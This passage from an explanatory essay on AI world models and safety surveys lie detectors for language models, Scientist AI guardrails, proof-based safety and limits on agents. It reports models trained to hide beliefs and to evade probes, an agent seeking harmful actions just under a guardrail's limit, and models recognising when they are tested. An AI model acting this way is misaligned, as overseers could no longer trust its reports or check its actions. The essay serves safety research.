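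Later tests support their doubts. To test a lie detector, researchers need to know that a model believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to hide a belief and checked for that belief in their written reasoning. When prompts led 31 open models to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable models. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 models trained to hide a belief. A detector that read the written reasoning still got 82 per cent right, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up there. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

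Developers could also make a model's knowledge harder to read, even by accident. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that training can teach a model to evade one method of reading it, and recommends using the method alongside other checks. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (2026) suggests fitting a probe to one type of lie and trying it on others to find out whether it detects lying in general.

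A bag of heuristics would be a deeper problem than a badly chosen probe. Suppose one rule in the system infers from the camera that the diamond is there, another infers from a door sensor that it is gone, and different outputs depend on different rules. Then the system has no single belief about the diamond to read. A probe would detect only one of the two conclusions, perhaps depending on the examples used to fit it, and the system might act on the other.

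Heuristics can still combine into a representation that researchers can read and edit, as Othello-GPT's local rules do in forming a single representation of the board. The hope of reading a model's beliefs therefore depends on whether its heuristics combine in this way for the facts that matter to safety. A model without stable beliefs might also be less able to sustain a long deception, though it could still make harmful false statements.

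### A predictor without goals

Developers could build a world model that people can question, instead of searching a finished network for one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain its observations with a second program that uses those theories to answer questions. It would have no goals in the world, and its developers would not train it to imitate or please people. The design is meant to separate prediction from steering and keep only prediction.

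Scientist AI could help with research and also act as a guardrail for an agent that does have goals. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the chance was too high. This guardrail would be separate from the agent, unlike LeCun's, which are part of the system that acts.

Even with perfect estimates, the limit would have to be very low. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with a chance of disaster up to one in a million, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each right at the limit and independent of the others. Over a year, the chance of at least one disaster is

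1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 31 per cent

Most actions would be much safer than that. But an agent that looked for harmful actions just under the limit could bring the total close to this figure, so the guardrail would also have to evaluate the agent's actions together.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can build a superhuman predictor that doesn't steer. To predict something new in physics, a system may have to design an experiment, find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change its plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. This objection is strong against a machine meant to make discoveries by itself, but weaker against a guardrail that only answers questions from data it already has. Such a guardrail would, however, be least reliable about actions unlike anything in those data.

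People could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which of a thousand plans would be most likely to make them rich, carrying out that plan, and asking again. Although the predictor would have no goals of its own, it would serve those of its users, so someone would still have to control who could use it and what they could ask for.

### Proofs about a written model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues, makes a stricter proposal with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. Some versions require only a proof that the chance of failure is below a certain limit.

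For example, suppose an AI system controls the traffic lights at a junction. The world model describes how fast cars travel and how long they take to stop. The specification requires that cars from two crossing roads never be in the junction at the same time. The proof would show that the system always leaves enough time between one green light and the next, so nobody would need to know what goes on inside the system.

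Proofs of this kind used to take a lot of work to write. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified an enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that length is becoming much less of an obstacle. But mathematicians had already stated exactly what that proof had to show. For a road junction, somebody has to decide what to include in the world model, and if they forget ice on the road, they can't discover the omission from a proof.

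Brooks made much the same objection to Shakey, whose list recorded a doorway as clear when a box was standing in it. Any plan that followed logically from the list could still fail. Craik, who favoured models, also thought every model must break down somewhere. A proof about a written model has the same weakness, and may be more misleading than Shakey's list because people tend to trust proofs.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the model can be cautious instead of complete. An engineer designs a lift to hold more weight than its passengers could have, without predicting who will use it. The designers of the traffic lights could likewise assume that every road is icy. They could also follow Brooks's advice in part, by comparing the model's predictions with the sensor readings and turning all the lights red if the two differ.

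This works for junctions and lifts because people can list the few quantities that matter. It is much less promising for an assistant that sends emails and writes software for thousands of customers. A cautious model of everything people might do with the assistant's emails would permit almost any outcome, so the verifier could prove hardly any action safe.

### Where each view leads research

People who think language models have usable representations have a reason to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. If they are right, researchers might find a plan to deceive before the model carries it out. Marcus and others who think the models lack stable representations have more reason to judge them by their behaviour, since the models may have no consistent beliefs to find.

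Testing from outside is also less reliable if models can recognise tests. On some of the standard tests that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues examined, three leading models gave answers suggesting that they were being tested more than 83 per cent of the time. The researchers recommend that developers publish such figures alongside their safety results. Evaluators can also combine the two approaches. If the method that worked on Hua and colleagues' specially trained model also works on ordinary ones, evaluators could use it to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and then observe its behaviour.

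A third approach, limiting what AI systems may do, depends least on what is inside them. A hospital can refuse to let an agent change prescriptions without knowing whether the agent has a world model or a bag of heuristics. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such limits, although they expect AI to remain an ordinary technology. Hinton, who expects AI to become more intelligent than people, also wants limits, and in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.
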